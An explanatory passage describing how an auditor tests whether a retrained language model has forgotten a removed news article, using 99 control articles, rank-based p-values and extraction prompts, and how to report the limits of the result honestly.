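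For comparison, the newspaper supplies 99 local investigations of similar length, published after the developer collected its data. The auditor searches for near-duplicates of these too and replaces any that have one. Before seeing any results, the auditor chooses a single score for a whole article, such as the average log-probability of its tokens. Testing all 1,151 passages separately at the 1% level would produce about 12 false alarms on average, even if the model had memorized none of them.

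The auditor tests the old model first. Suppose the footbridge article scores higher than all 99 controls, giving p = 0.01. This shows that the test can detect the model's memory of the article. Without that check, a pass after retraining might mean only that the test was too weak.

Suppose 11 controls score at least as high as the article in the retrained model. Then p = (1 + 11)/100 = 0.12, and the test no longer gives good evidence that the model has memorized the text. If p had stayed at 0.01, the auditor would have to look for a missed copy. The retellings could also keep p that low, because they expose the model to more text about the bridge and the people involved than about the subjects of the controls.

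The auditor also tries to extract the article using prompts of different lengths, with the developer's output filter switched off. Any continuation of at least 50 tokens that closely matches the article counts as a failure, unless that text was in the prompt.

If the model passes, the auditor can report that the developer removed every copy that differed from the article by at most five edits per 50 tokens, and that neither test then detected its wording. The report should also list the 11 pages that stayed. Seven of them retell the story in English, so the council clerk should not take the result to mean that the model has forgotten the accusation.
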